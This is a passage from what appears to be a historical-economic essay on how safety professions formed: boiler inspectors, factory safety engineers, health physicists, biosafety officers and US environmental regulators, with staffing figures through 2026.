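| Left for office costs and profit | $10 | $27 |

Inspection saves the insurer $32 in expected claims and costs $15. More generally, it pays for itself through lower claims when

(p₀ − p₁) × L > c

where p₀ is the yearly chance of an explosion without inspection, p₁ is the chance with it, L is what the insurer would have to pay, and c is the cost of inspecting. If the policy covered only $1,000, the same repairs would save $8 and the visit would lose money. Some British insurers seem to have made this calculation. Steam users often bought a policy for a nominal sum, perhaps £100, to get a cheap inspection, and the insurer sometimes did not bother to inspect.

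An average boiler was much safer than the corroded pair in the example. Britain recorded about 48 explosions a year in the 1860s, or at most one for every 2,000 boilers. At that rate, the two-boiler plant would cost its insurer about $4 a year in claims, so even a perfect inspector could not save $15. But owners of bad boilers have the most reason to buy insurance, so a company that insures boilers without inspecting them first will attract worse risks than average. Many customers also wanted the inspection itself. Members of the Manchester association paid for inspections for nine years before it offered any guarantee.

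Much of the premium was therefore a fee for engineering, and this still seems to be true. Figures from the Missouri Department of Insurance's *The Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company* and its *Company search* show that Hartford earned about $1.58 million in boiler and machinery premiums in the state in 2022 and 2023, and incurred losses of about $310,000, or 20 percent of premiums. Losses were 33 percent of premiums in 2022 and 3 percent in 2023, so a single state is only a rough guide. Actuaries long left the field alone. One of them, Seymour Smith, wrote that most people considered it "the exclusive domain of the engineer".

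Hartford's engineers had a strong bargaining position because the company could refuse cover until the owner made repairs. In February 1869, its inspectors made 180 trips and examined 332 of the roughly 2,500 boilers in the company's care, according to Scientific American's *Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance* (1869). In November 1889, they made 4,914 trips and visited 9,204 boilers. As a rough estimate, if each inspector made one or two trips per working day, Hartford needed four to eight inspectors in 1869 and 95 to 190 twenty years later. The company grew this much without any general American law on factory boilers.

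The work also became more standardised. A Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company (1907) report on two boilers records that the inspector looked inside for scale, corrosion and pitting, then checked the braces, the seams and the openings to the gauges and valves. Another trained inspector could repeat these checks a year later and compare the results.

### From company rules to a common code

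In 1905 a boiler exploded at a shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, and killed dozens of people. The state responded with legal rules for building and operating boilers. Other states wrote different rules, so a boiler could be legal in one state and illegal in the next. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) drew up a model code in 1914 and 1915 that any state could adopt. In 1919 the chief boiler inspectors of several states and cities formed the National Board of Boiler and Pressure Vessel Inspectors to apply the code consistently and set common qualifications for inspectors.

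Ferguson (1987), in *Risk and the American Engineering Profession*, writes that no device performs exactly as its designers expect, and that engineers have learned a great deal from failures that did serious harm. The boiler code turned some of this knowledge into rules on materials, thickness and joints, so inspectors no longer had to learn it from explosions. It also gave inspectors a shared body of knowledge and a test of competence, two features of a profession that the men of 1838 had lacked. But the code came almost fifty years after Hartford hired its first inspectors, so it cannot be the reason their jobs existed.

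### When employers began to pay for injuries

American factory injuries were also on public record. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The job safety law of 1970* (1981) describes state reports from the 1870s and 1880s that recorded many accidents with unguarded belts, gears and pulleys. Unions used such findings to campaign for factory laws, starting with the Massachusetts Factory Act of 1877, but most factories still had no safety staff of their own.

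In *History of Workplace Safety in the United States, 1880-1970*, Aldrich blames how little accidents cost employers. An employer could usually defeat a lawsuit by showing that the worker had accepted the risk, had been partly at fault or had been hurt by a fellow employee's mistake. Surveys from about 1900 found that only about half of the families of workers killed on the job recovered anything, and the average payment was about half a year's wages.

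A federal law of 1908 restricted these defences for railroads that crossed state lines. A worker's death that had cost a railroad perhaps $200 now cost about $2,000. New York passed the first state workers' compensation law in 1910, and 44 states passed such laws between 1911 and 1921. Injured workers received a fixed payment without having to prove that the employer was negligent, but gave up the right to sue. The U.S. Department of Labor's *Progressive Ideas* explains that employers swapped unpredictable lawsuits for a regular insurance premium, which supporters argued would fall as a firm's accident record improved.

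The railroad figures show how this could create a job. About 2.5 of every 1,000 American railroad workers died at work in 1901, so a company with 8,000 workers would have lost about 20 that year. Those deaths would have cost the company $4,000 at the pre-1908 figure of $200 each, and $40,000 at the later figure of $2,000 each. If a safety engineer cost $2,000 a year and prevented two deaths, the company would have spent $2,000 to save $400 before 1908, and the same $2,000 to save $4,000 afterwards.

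The same arithmetic explains why small firms did not hire safety engineers. A workshop with 40 workers and the same death rate as the railroad would average one death every ten years, so preventing every death would save it only $200 a year. According to Aldrich, small companies also paid essentially the same premium whatever their accident record, and compensation laws had little effect on them. But an insurer that covered 200 such workshops would face the same bill as the railroad, and could afford a safety engineer to travel between them.

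Insurers did employ such people, known as casualty inspectors. In 1911 a group of them founded a practitioners' society that became the American Society of Safety Engineers. Large companies set up safety departments run by engineers, and in 1913 they founded the National Safety Council as an employers' group for sharing information. Both organizations were founded after the first paid safety jobs appeared, which matches the early steps of Wilensky's sequence.

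Accidents fell where these departments were strongest. In the steel industry, deaths per million hours worked dropped from 0.40 in 1910–13 to 0.13 in 1937–39, and injuries dropped from 44.1 to 11.7. Aldrich also attributes safer manufacturing in general to lower staff turnover and electric power, so safety engineers do not deserve all the credit.

The timing supports Aldrich's explanation, but not perfectly. U.S. Steel feared that bad conditions would cause worker unrest, so it hired safety engineers and started its own accident relief scheme while reformers were still designing the compensation system. The states passed their compensation laws over ten years, so comparing safety hiring between states that acted early and those that acted late would be a better test than the national sequence of events.

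### Weighing the causes

Disasters explain the timing of some laws well. The *Moselle* explosion came just before the 1838 act, and the Brockton explosion came before the Massachusetts rules. The encyclopedia entry *Steamboat Act of 1852* reports that seven explosions killed more than 700 people in the eight months before the 1852 act. That may be too high, because the rates calculated by Langlois and colleagues imply only about 390 explosion deaths on the western rivers in 1851 and 1852 combined. Steamboat travel was already becoming safer per mile when Congress passed the act. Legislators seem to have responded more to shocking individual accidents than to the overall risk.

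Boiler explosions in Britain killed nearly 1,200 people in the 1850s and 1860s but did not lead to an inspection law. The historian Oliver MacDonagh argued that Victorian reform came when conditions grew intolerable. Bartrip objects that nobody can test this, because any conditions that people put up with were by definition tolerable. Deaths alone did not produce laws in America either. *Gently Down the Stream* (2002) describes how the steamboat laws were delayed by opposition from owners, disputes about the causes of explosions and doubts about Congress's constitutional powers.

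Liability created safety jobs when employers had to pay. The 1838 act made it easier to win a lawsuit, but few people sued, and Britain's Fatal Accidents Act was equally ineffective against steam users. Workers' compensation made payment routine, and safety departments spread soon afterwards. This is the best evidence in either case for a single cause. But liability does not explain the Manchester inspectors, whose employers faced little of it. Those manufacturers wanted to protect their own mills and avoid government regulation, so the threat of a law may have created jobs before any law existed.

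Engineering knowledge was necessary but took effect slowly. The Franklin Institute finished its experiments in 1836, sixteen years before Congress required pressure tests. Unions had a clearer influence on the law. *A Short History of Occupational Safety and Health in the United States* (Rosner and Markowitz, 2020) treats safety as part of workers' long struggle for better pay, hours and conditions. British unions wanted the state to examine boiler-minders, and said employers opposed this because qualified men would cost more. That dispute fits Larson's view that a credential is partly a way to raise the price of labour.

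State law added the most safety jobs when it made inspection compulsory. Britain's voluntary system reached less than a fifth of boilers after fifteen years. In most American states today, an inspection by the insurer's qualified staff satisfies the legal requirement, according to the trade guide Boiler Connection's *How Boiler Insurance and Inspections Work Together*. A law can therefore enlarge the safety workforce without adding many public employees. Hartford alone employs more than 1,200 engineers, inspectors and technicians, about half of its staff.

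## Can a safety profession form before a public disaster?

Boiler inspectors and factory safety engineers found work only after decades of deaths. Radiation protection seems to be an exception. In 1942, scientists working on the secret American atomic bomb project at the University of Chicago set up a group of eight people to protect their colleagues from radiation. They called the work health physics, and it grew into a profession with its own courses, society and examination before the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, the worst in American commercial nuclear power. Yet health physicists did not prevent that accident, and their profession has been shrinking since the mid-1990s.

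### Forty years of known injuries

Doctors began using X-rays almost as soon as Wilhelm Röntgen discovered them in 1895, and the harm quickly became clear. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Health Physics & Nuclear Medicine Before the Manhattan Project* (2017), the Boston dentist William Rollins showed that X-rays could kill guinea pigs and their unborn young. In 1899 the British Roentgen Society set up a committee to collect evidence of injuries. Kathren and Tarr (1974), in *The Origins of the Health Physics Society*, write that the committee struggled because the data conflicted and many people firmly believed X-rays were harmless. Manufacturers put radium into medicines, cosmetics and luminous paint. By the late 1920s American newspapers were following the lawsuits of young women who had fallen ill after using the paint on watch dials.

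Researchers also learned to measure exposure. In 1924 the physicist Arthur Mutscheller proposed the first limit, a monthly dose of one hundredth of the amount that reddens skin. Workers began to wear badges containing photographic film, which darkens when radiation hits it. Experts lowered the limit several times in the 1930s.

Health physics, the profession of radiation protection, formed before any nuclear disaster but well after the first radiation injuries. By 1942, radiation had been harming people for more than forty years, and there had been a dose limit for eighteen. Radiologists' societies had committees on protection, but Kathren and Tarr report that few people spent even half their time on it before the atomic bomb project.

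### From eight people to a society

The laboratory at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, another site of the bomb project, began formal training in radiation protection in 1944. After the war the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), a civilian government agency, took over the project and paid for fellowships in health physics. Elda Anderson, who ran the teaching at Oak Ridge from 1949, often asked her students where they expected to be in ten years. She wanted them to become a separate profession and not "get lost in the shuffle", as Kathren and Tarr put it.

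One of those students, Saul Harris, published a letter in 1952 calling for a society. The executive secretary of the American Industrial Hygiene Association replied that radiation protection was simply a part of occupational health getting new emphasis. Abbott would call this a contest over jurisdiction. The hygienists had some official support, because the federal civil service classified health physicists as specialised industrial hygienists. Some health physicists also thought they would do better inside a larger association.

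In June 1955, attendees at a conference at Ohio State University voted 180 to 15 to form a Health Physics Society. The organisers had handed out a leaflet with ten options, including affiliation with the hygienists or the nuclear engineers. The society began with dues of $2 a year, no journal and no paid officers. Members argued about affiliation for two more years before a committee recommended staying independent. The society had 628 members after its first year, more than 1,000 by early 1958 and nearly 3,000 by 1966.

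Certification came quickly, partly because other scientists had treated health physics as only semi-professional. The society established the American Board of Health Physics in 1959. It chose 100 especially well-qualified people to certify without a written examination, although some members objected. Fifteen others took the first examination in June 1960. They scored 58.7 percent on average, and the board certified thirteen of them. All certified health physicists had to sign a code of ethics.

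These dates fit the early part of Wilensky's sequence well, with full-time jobs in 1942, training in 1944 and an association in 1955. The later steps fit less well because a private certificate took the place of a licensing law and arrived at the same time as the code of ethics. No law required anyone to hire the first eight, so Edelman and Dobbin's account does not explain how the work began.

### What made early hiring possible

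The arrival of a single employer best explains the change in 1942, since there were already victims and film badges before then. The bomb project, and later the AEC, paid for the research, the factories, the safety staff and their training. Unlike Larson's doctors, health physicists did not have to win over customers or a legislature, and no competitor could undercut the project by leaving out safety. The AEC dominated the profession for years. Eleven of the thirteen people on the society's first permanent board came from the commission or the projects and laboratories it sponsored. The other two came from the Canadian nuclear laboratory at Chalk River and the insurance company Liberty Mutual.

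But a powerful state employer does not always hire safety staff for everyone at risk. The Atomic Energy Commission was for many years the only buyer of American uranium, yet it declined to set radiation standards for the mines, and hundreds of miners later died of lung cancer. The first health physicists protected the Manhattan Project's own scientists and factory workers, whereas the miners worked for private companies.

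Secrecy probably helped too, though the evidence is weaker. Most workers in a secret plant could not find out what they were handling, and ordinary inspectors and insurers could not come in to check, so protection had to come from inside the plant. But health physics kept growing in the 1950s, when much nuclear work became public, so it did not depend on secrecy for long. Secrecy may even have slowed the profession, since thirteen years passed between the first health physics group and the founding of the profession's society.

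Measurable doses gave health physicists daily work. In 1979 a nuclear worker could receive at most 3 rems (a unit of radiation dose) in three months, according to the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island (1979). Suppose a repair exposes a worker to half a rem an hour. The worker reaches the limit after six hours, so a twelve-hour repair needs at least two people. Someone has to measure the radiation in the room, plan who goes in and keep the records. If better shielding halves the dose rate, one person can do the whole repair, so the employer can see how the health physicist's advice helps.

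Film badges record workers' radiation exposure, but they can't be used to estimate the chance of a reactor accident. Health physicists had a clear job as long as the reactor worked normally, but other people were mostly responsible for keeping it under control.

### The accident at Three Mile Island

At four in the morning on 28 March 1979, a pump that supplied cooling water at Three Mile Island stopped, and the reactor shut itself down. Pressure rose and a relief valve opened, as it should have, but it stuck open and let the cooling water escape. A control room light showed only that the valve had received a signal to close, and the operators believed it had closed. Other instruments led them to think there was too much water in the system, so they cut the emergency cooling from 1,000 gallons a minute to less than 100. About half the fuel melted, according to *Lessons From the 1979 Accident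 at Three Mile Island*, a fact sheet from the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade group.

Very little radiation reached the public. The highest estimated dose to anyone outside the plant was 70 millirems, about as much as people in the area received from natural sources in seven months.

President Jimmy Carter appointed a twelve-member commission, chaired by Dartmouth College president John Kemeny, to investigate the Three Mile Island accident. The Kemeny Commission concluded that the fundamental problems were "people-related problems and not equipment problems". It did not put all the blame on the operators, who had scored above the national average in their federal licensing examinations. But a candidate could fail the section on emergency procedures and still pass overall, and the law required no minimum education. The company's training department had too few instructors, and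 they were no better educated than their students. The training simulator could not reproduce the combination of readings that confused the operators on the morning of the accident.

Warnings had also failed to reach the control room. Relief valves had stuck open nine times before at plants built by the same manufacturer, Babcock & Wilcox. After one of these incidents, in 1977, a senior engineer at Babcock & Wilcox urged the company to give operators clear instructions about emergency cooling. The operators still had no such instructions when the accident happened thirteen months later.

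Engineers had studied reactor safety for decades, but they had concentrated on the sudden break of a huge pipe, which automatic equipment has to handle because people would be too slow. A small leak develops gradually, so operators have time to make things better or worse. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which had taken over the AEC's regulatory work, had only a weak and understaffed branch to monitor operator training. This was probably the part of nuclear plant safety work that most needed more people.

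Health physicists worked at Three Mile Island, and their part of the response also went badly. Their emergency control centre was in an area that became uninhabitable within hours, and they were short of respirators and clean air. Three workers received 3 to 4 rems, above the quarterly limit. The company had left its iodine filters running continuously before the accident, which had used up some of their capacity. The profession was 37 years old by then, but the NRC still let each power company decide what to teach its workers about radiation and how often.

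### New jobs after the accident

Within nine months of the 1979 Three Mile Island accident, the power companies had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to promote the safe and reliable operation of nuclear plants. A year after the accident, an INPO spokesman said in Time's *Lessons Learned in a Year* that the industry used to train people as though plants never went wrong. In 1985 INPO set up a national academy that reviews and accredits the companies' training for all key jobs.

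The companies had a good reason to act together. The Kemeny Commission warned that parts of the industry and its regulator would destroy public confidence and end nuclear power unless they changed fundamentally. A badly run plant could therefore ruin companies that had nothing to do with it. Manchester's mill owners had also organised their own boiler inspections, partly to keep the government out. INPO did not keep the government out, because the NRC was adding rules and inspectors at the same time.

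One new rule created the shift technical advisor, a person with scientific or engineering training who is always available to help the operators understand an emergency. Keeping one advisor on duty around the clock takes about five people, so doing this for each of the 72 reactors operating in the United States in 1979 would have taken roughly 360 people.

The NRC also expanded a programme, begun shortly before the accident, that stationed inspectors permanently at nuclear plants. The NRC's *Fact Sheet on Plant Safety Performance After the TMI-2 Accident* lists the placement of at least two resident inspectors among the major changes. Two inspectors for each of the 72 reactors would total 144.

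Formal training rules took much longer. Some requirements for nuclear workers existed before the accident, but the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Worker Training* dates the final federal training regulations to April 1993. INPO had established its academy eight years earlier.

The plants themselves hired far more people than the NRC did. Devanney, in *Manning Madness*, an essay arguing that American nuclear plants are absurdly overstaffed, quotes these figures from a 2013 report by the consulting firm Navigant:

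| Period | Median staff of a US nuclear plant |
|---|---|
| 1975–79 | 241 |
| 1980–84 | 426 |
| 1990–95 | 913 |

Navigant attributed the growth to new NRC rules and to the demands the industry made on itself through INPO. The figures cover all staff, including clerks and maintenance crews, so they do not measure how many of the new employees worked on safety. Newer plants were often larger, but staffing also grew at the Yankee Rowe plant in Massachusetts, which had 65 employees in 1960 and 265 when it closed in the early 1990s, with the same single reactor throughout. A general boom in nuclear work does not explain the first jump either. *Occupational employment in nuclear-related activities, 1981* estimates that all nuclear-related employment, including weapons production, grew by only about 10 percent between 1977 and 1981.

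Little more than a quarter of the increase in the table had happened by the early 1980s. Measuring the accident's effect on staffing after five years would have missed most of the growth, though other pressures had more time to raise the later figures.

### The decline of health physics

Health physics also kept growing after the accident. *Health physics workforce in the United States* (Noska, Borrás and colleagues, 2023) reports that the profession peaked in the mid-1990s, then shrank as older members retired, fewer graduates replaced them and nuclear power needed fewer specialists.

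Many people in the field blame Three Mile Island for the decline in US radiation professionals. An educator in Physics Today's *Alarm sounded over declining US radiation professional workforce* (2023) recalls that students at the time expected nuclear work to disappear. The Oak Ridge Institute for Science and Education's *Health Physics Enrollments & Degrees Survey Data* (2017) only partly supports this explanation.

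| Year | Health physics degrees awarded | Students enrolled |
|---|---|---|
| 1975 | over 400 | nearly 1,200 |
| 2000–01 | about 130 (2001) | just under 400 (2000) |
| 2007 | nearly 200 | nearly 700 |
| 2015 | about 150 | about 400 |

The number of degrees peaked four years before the accident, and the number of bachelor's degrees peaked in 1978, the last year for three decades in which anyone ordered a new American power reactor. Enrolment did not fall below 1,000 until 1987. It was back at about 1,100 in 1994, then fell by almost two thirds in six years. The accident may have contributed to the decline by discouraging the construction of new plants, but students did not leave the subject straight away.

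The number of health physics degree programmes fell from 58 in 1975 to 22 in 2015. Universities awarded 120 degrees in the field in 2019–20, and only one of those graduates is known to have joined a nuclear power company, although the plans of 32 others are unknown.

Membership of the Health Physics Society has also fallen, but it is unclear by how much. Physics Today gives 4,277 members in 2013 and 3,081 in 2020, a 28 percent drop. Noska and colleagues give almost the same figure for 2020 but say it is 14 percent lower than in 2003, which implies about 3,600 members in 2003. Both can be right only if membership grew by almost a fifth between 2003 and 2013, when the society was publicly worrying about its decline. The 2020 figure is close to that of 1966.

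### Twenty years of warnings

The society noticed in 2002 that its members were getting older and that few students were joining. It appointed a task force, which reported a "human capital crisis" in 2004. The task force's survey identified about 6,700 radiation protection professionals across all sectors, not counting part-time staff and some consultants (Health Physics Society, 2024).

In *The WARP Initiative*, a 2013 article, Pryor, a past president of the society, writes that the same report identified a need for at least 6,700 new professionals in the near term. The report's count of people already working seems to have been mistaken for an estimate of how many more the country needed. If so, the error made the shortage look enormous, because it implied that the entire workforce had to be replaced within a few years.

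Pryor was reporting on a workshop held that July by the National Council on Radiation Protection and Measurements, which advises the US government. The council invited about fifty people from government, universities, professional societies and companies to discuss where the radiation professionals had gone. Federal agencies, the nuclear industry and private firms all said they generally had enough staff for now but worried about retirements. The council still concluded in 2015 that the country faced a severe shortage.

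Noska and colleagues found nothing in the published literature to confirm the predicted shortage. Many health physicists had delayed retirement because of the weak economy after 2008. Demand had also fallen, because thirteen nuclear plants had closed since 2013 and the expected wave of new ones never came. The warnings had focused more on expected retirements and graduations than on how many health physicists employers would need.

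A shortage may have developed since then. Two researchers collected 643 advertisements for radiation protection jobs over about eight months to February 2021. Roughly 64 a month were for professionals, which would be about 770 a year, or more than six for every new graduate. The true gap must be smaller, because experienced people move between jobs and recruits also come from other sciences. Thomas Johnson, who teaches health physics at Colorado State University, told Physics Today that a graduate with a master's degree could earn more than $100,000 at a federal site, while a state agency might offer less than $50,000. Vacancies at state agencies may therefore be due more to low pay than to a shortage of health physicists.

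Some of the decline may be a result of success. M. P. Moeller suggested in 2017 that radiation protection had become so effective that cheaper safety generalists could run it. Abbott's theory predicts the same for work that has become routine. Noska and colleagues accept that generalists can do some of the work in ideal conditions, but think that emergencies still require specialists. Employers have little reason to keep specialists on staff for a rare accident, so most health physicists treat emergency planning as a side duty.

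Radiation biology, a neighbouring field, suffered when it lost a staffing mandate. American hospital departments that trained cancer doctors in radiotherapy once had to have a radiation biologist on staff, but the accrediting board dropped the rule when departments could not find enough of them. Jacqueline Williams, a radiation biologist, told Physics Today that this turned a declining profession into a dying one. About 500 radiation biologists remain in the United States.

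Estimates of the number of American health physicists range from 3,200 to 7,000, depending on who counts as one. Government statistics don't separate them from other physicists. About 1,300 hold the board's certificate, roughly the same number as in 2003.

Nuclear plants are most often said to have 3,700 to 3,800 radiation protection staff. Only about 400 of them are in jobs that require a four-year degree, so most fall outside the narrower definitions of a health physicist. The figure seems to date from a 2004 Health Physics Society survey, which found about 2,940 permanent and 800 to 850 temporary staff at nuclear plants, or 3,740 to 3,790 in total. Noska and colleagues cite that survey for their total of about 3,700. The survey total was about 36 people for each of the 104 reactors then operating. The number of staff is probably lower now, since more plants have closed than opened.

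### Biosafety, a second early start

Biosafety officers protect laboratory workers and the public from dangerous organisms. Their profession also grew out of a secret weapons programme, the US Army's work on biological warfare at Camp Detrick in Maryland. Safety staff from the Army's laboratories began holding yearly meetings in 1955 and later opened them to outsiders. Biosafety too had known victims, because laboratory workers had been catching the diseases they studied since the nineteenth century. By 1976 the microbiologist Robert Pike had collected 3,921 cases of these infections.

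In the early 1970s, biologists learned to join DNA from different species. Some feared that they might accidentally create a bacterium that spread disease or cancer, and in 1974 a group of leading researchers asked their colleagues to pause certain experiments. Nobody was known to have fallen ill from the new technique when about 140 scientists met in February 1975 at the Asilomar conference centre in California. They agreed that most of the work could resume, with precautions that matched the estimated danger of each experiment. Riskier experiments would need more secure laboratories, and often weakened bacteria that could not survive outside them.

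The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main funder of American medical research, turned these ideas into guidelines in 1976. Universities that took its money had to set up committees to review the experiments. Later versions also required a biosafety officer wherever researchers worked on a large scale or with the more dangerous organisms. An institution that ignored the guidelines could lose its funding, though they were not a general law. In 1984 the people doing this work founded the American Biological Safety Association.

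The committees created a lot of safety work but few safety jobs, because most of their members were scientists who reviewed colleagues' proposals alongside their own research. Similarly, German machinists serve as safety representatives alongside their regular work.

### Did an early start prevent later failures?

Health physics and biosafety both had a dominant funder that could demand safety work without waiting for a law. The AEC employed people or paid their employers, and the NIH attached conditions to its grants. The other possible causes, secrecy and a way to measure each worker's exposure, look less essential in biosafety. Journalists attended the Asilomar meeting, and biosafety officers have nothing like a film badge, because an infection usually shows itself only when someone falls ill. Both fields had known victims, so neither shows that a profession can form around a danger that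 has never hurt anyone. Asilomar comes closest, because the danger it addressed was hypothetical, but it drew on experience with ordinary laboratory infections.

It is hard to tell how much harm the early specialists prevented. The low public doses at Three Mile Island are poor evidence that health physics worked, because the plant held back almost all the dangerous material. According to the Kemeny Commission, 13 to 17 curies of radioactive iodine escaped, while about 7.5 million curies stayed in the reactor's cooling system. Gene splicing has caused no known epidemic, but most of the experiments might have been harmless even without biosafety officers. The NIH began relaxing its rules in 1978 as biologists concluded that their first fears had been exaggerated.

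The failures that did happen mostly involved dangers other than the one that had first brought the specialists together. In 2014 a laboratory at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in Atlanta sent out anthrax bacteria that it wrongly believed were dead, and dozens of employees may have been exposed. That summer, workers on the NIH campus found forgotten vials of smallpox in a storage room. Both institutions had long employed biosafety staff, but neither incident involved the engineered organisms that had worried the scientists at Asilomar.

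The neglected danger at Three Mile Island was a small leak. A 1974 study for the Atomic Energy Commission had calculated that small leaks were much more likely than the huge pipe breaks engineers were preparing for, and could do just as much damage. The Kemeny Commission concluded from the study's figures that the industry should have expected such an accident within its first 400 reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor running for one year). American plants had passed that total by the time of the accident in March 1979, but the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had not used the study systematically when it reviewed their designs.

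## How did environmental law create a large workforce?

Pollution comes from factories, farms, towns and vehicles with millions of different owners, so no single funder could demand safety work from all of them, unlike in health physics and biosafety, where the main funders had done so. From about 1970 the United States, and later Europe, relied on statutes instead. Polluters had to apply for permits, measure what they released and pay for equipment to reduce it. By 2023 the European Union's environmental economy provided the equivalent of 5.8 million full-time jobs, but most of its workers build or run things such as sewage works and wind farms. Far fewer assess environmental risks, and they are hard to count from official statistics.

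### From sewers to statutes

City governments handled most pollution control in the nineteenth century. Sanitary engineers designed sewers and water supplies, mainly to stop cholera and typhoid. Factory smoke and chemical waste got less attention, although from the 1860s Britain had inspectors for alkali works, which gave off acid fumes.

According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Environmental Protection Agency* (2026), some American states and towns had pollution laws before Congress did, and Congress modeled its own laws on some of the state ones. It passed laws on pesticides in 1947, water in 1948 and air in 1955, but different departments administered them. In 1970 President Richard Nixon merged most of this work into the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which opened that December with staff from the health, interior and agriculture departments, among others. Congress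 then gave the agency much stricter laws to enforce, on air in 1970, water in 1972, hazardous waste in 1976 and the clean-up of old dumps in 1980.

European countries tightened their laws over the same period. The European Community made impact assessments compulsory for many large projects in 1985, and in 1991 it required all but the smallest towns to collect and treat their sewage. Sanitary engineers were well placed for the new work, since people who understood sewage could also learn to treat industrial waste. Many universities renamed sanitary engineering "environmental engineering". Abbott's theory predicts that an occupation with general knowledge will expand in this way.

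### How one statute creates jobs

The National Environmental Policy Act, which Nixon signed on 1 January 1970, requires federal agencies to write a detailed statement before they go ahead with a major project that would significantly affect the environment. The statement must describe the project's likely effects and the alternatives, but the Act sets no pollution limits. The requirement also applies to projects that an agency only funds or licenses, so it affects many private developers too.

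Suppose a federal agency wants to pay for a bridge across a marsh. Besides engineers, it needs people to count the wading birds, test the mud for heavy metals and predict the traffic noise. The agency hires a consultancy, which employs two biologists and a noise specialist and sends the mud to a commercial laboratory. Other public bodies comment on the draft report, so they need biologists too. Local opponents may hire another to look for mistakes. After a few years of such projects, students can see that the subject leads to jobs, and universities have a reason to teach it.

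The act does not say how detailed a statement must be, so it is a good example of the vague laws that Edelman and Dobbin studied. Courts soon raised the standard. In a 1971 case about the Calvert Cliffs nuclear plant in Maryland, a federal appeals court ruled that the Atomic Energy Commission's rules fell short of the act. A weak statement could now delay a project, so agencies had good reason to pay for longer ones.

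The number of people who write statements depends on how many statements there are and how long each one takes:

writers (FTE) = statements per year × hours per statement ÷ hours in a working year

In a hypothetical example, writing 40 environmental impact statements a year at 4,500 hours each would take 100 full-time writers, each working 1,800 hours a year. If fear of lawsuits doubled the hours per statement, it would take 200 writers, even though there would be no more projects or pollution than before.

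Pollution permits create steadier work than impact statements, for which demand falls when developers stop building. Under the Clean Water Act, a factory that discharges waste into a river needs a permit, has to test its discharge and report the results, and must renew the permit at least every five years. The demand for samplers, laboratory chemists and permit reviewers therefore depends on how many factories are operating.

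Employment data from 2011 show people on both sides of this exchange. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages in Green Goods and Services* (2012) covers workplaces that did only environmental work, broadly defined. In professional and technical services, which includes consultancies and testing laboratories, the largest occupation was environmental scientist, with 12,130 jobs. That was almost half of all environmental scientist jobs at the workplaces covered. Many of the others were probably in public administration, which had 112,530 scientific jobs of all kinds.

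On 3 December 2026 President Donald Trump signed a law that streamlines environmental approvals and limits when and how opponents can challenge a project in court, according to CBS News' *Trump signs sweeping bipartisan permitting reform bill aimed at boosting energy projects*. Aaron Weiss of the Center for Western Priorities, a conservation group, argues in Utah Public Radio's *Trump signs “BAAJA” bill featuring sweeping federal reforms* (2026) that the 1970 act still requires public input but is now "toothless". The new law will show whether fear of lawsuits made statements so long. If it did, consultancies should lose work even on projects that still need a statement.

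### The Environmental Protection Agency's staff

The EPA publishes its staffing for every fiscal year since 1970, which makes it the easiest part of this workforce to follow.

| Fiscal year | Full-time equivalents | |
|---|---|---|
| 1970 | 4,084 | Before the agency opened |
| 1972 | 8,358 | |
| 1980 | 13,078 | |
| 1983 | 10,832 | Low point of the Reagan cuts |
| 1999 | 18,110 | Peak |
| 2016 | 14,779 | |
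| 2025 | 14,130 | Ceiling |
| 2026 | 12,312 | Ceiling |

The 1970 figure presumably includes staff from the programmes the agency took over. From 2017 the figures are the most staff the agency plans to have, so they can differ from the number at work.

The EPA's staff doubled in two years and tripled in ten. It then fell by 17 percent in three years, even though Congress had just passed the law on cleaning up old dumps. According to the Environmental Protection Network's *EPA Staffing Fact Sheet* (2026), President Ronald Reagan first sought cuts and then reversed course, and by 1988 the agency had more staff than when he took office. The network is an advocacy group with many former EPA employees.

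Estimates of how many people left the agency in 2025 vary widely. The agency's own figures, which the Congressional Research Service quotes, show a fall from 16,155 employees to 12,448, or 23 percent. Pew Research Center's *Federal workforce shrank 10% in Trump’s first year back in office* (2026) uses government-wide personnel data and gives a fall from 16,990 to 14,661, or 14 percent. The year-end figures differ by more than 2,200 people, possibly in part because the two sources differ in how they treat employees who had agreed to leave.

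The staff ceiling for 2026 is 32 percent below the 1999 peak and close to the 1979 level. Congress did not order a cut of this size, and the main pollution statutes stayed in force. Congress cut the agency's annual appropriation by about 3.5 percent between 2025 and 2026, while the staff ceiling fell by 13 percent. The Congressional Research Service explains that Congress influences staffing through the budget but has no direct role in setting the ceiling. A statute can therefore give an agency a duty without guaranteeing the staff to carry it out.

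The Environmental Protection Network says the EPA needs 15,500 people, over 3,000 more than it had in September 2025. The figure of 15,500 is the headcount from before the cuts, reduced by 4 percent to match Congress's cut to the operating budget. It is a fair estimate of the staff Congress meant to fund, but it does not measure how much work the statutes create.

The EPA employs only a small part of the public environmental workforce, because states handle many of the permits and inspections under federal law. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Green Goods and Services Summary* (2013) reports 164,952 green jobs in state public administration in 2011, more than nine times the EPA's staff that year. That figure includes conservation jobs, so the number of state pollution regulators was lower.

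### Protest or law?

Public alarm helped produce the statutes. The Congressional Research Service attributes support for federal action partly to the 1969 fire on the Cuyahoga River in Ohio, oil spills, worsening city air and fears about pesticides. Rachel Carson's book *Silent Spring* had made pesticides a national issue in 1962, and millions of Americans took part in the first Earth Day on 22 April 1970.

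The amount of damage does not explain the timing. The Cuyahoga had caught fire several times before, and a 1952 fire did far more harm without causing a national outcry. Legislators had responded to steamboat explosions in much the same way. Earth Day also came too late to explain everything that happened in 1970. Nixon had signed the National Environmental Policy Act almost four months earlier, and his advisory council recommended a single pollution agency in the same month as the protests. Earth Day may have had more influence on the clean air law that Congress passed in December.

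Environmental law explains the jobs better than protest does. Permits require factories to test their water year after year, long after the few months of embarrassment that follow a river fire. The EPA's staff grew by two thirds between 1983 and 1999, well after the first Earth Day, while Congress kept adding to the agency's duties.

But the cuts of the early 1980s and of 2025 show that a statute alone does not keep people employed. In 1983 the agency's head, Anne Gorsuch, resigned in a scandal over the toxic-waste clean-up programme, and staffing began to rise the following year. One episode is weak evidence, but it suggests that public pressure can protect enforcement jobs as well as help to create them.

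### What counts as a green job?

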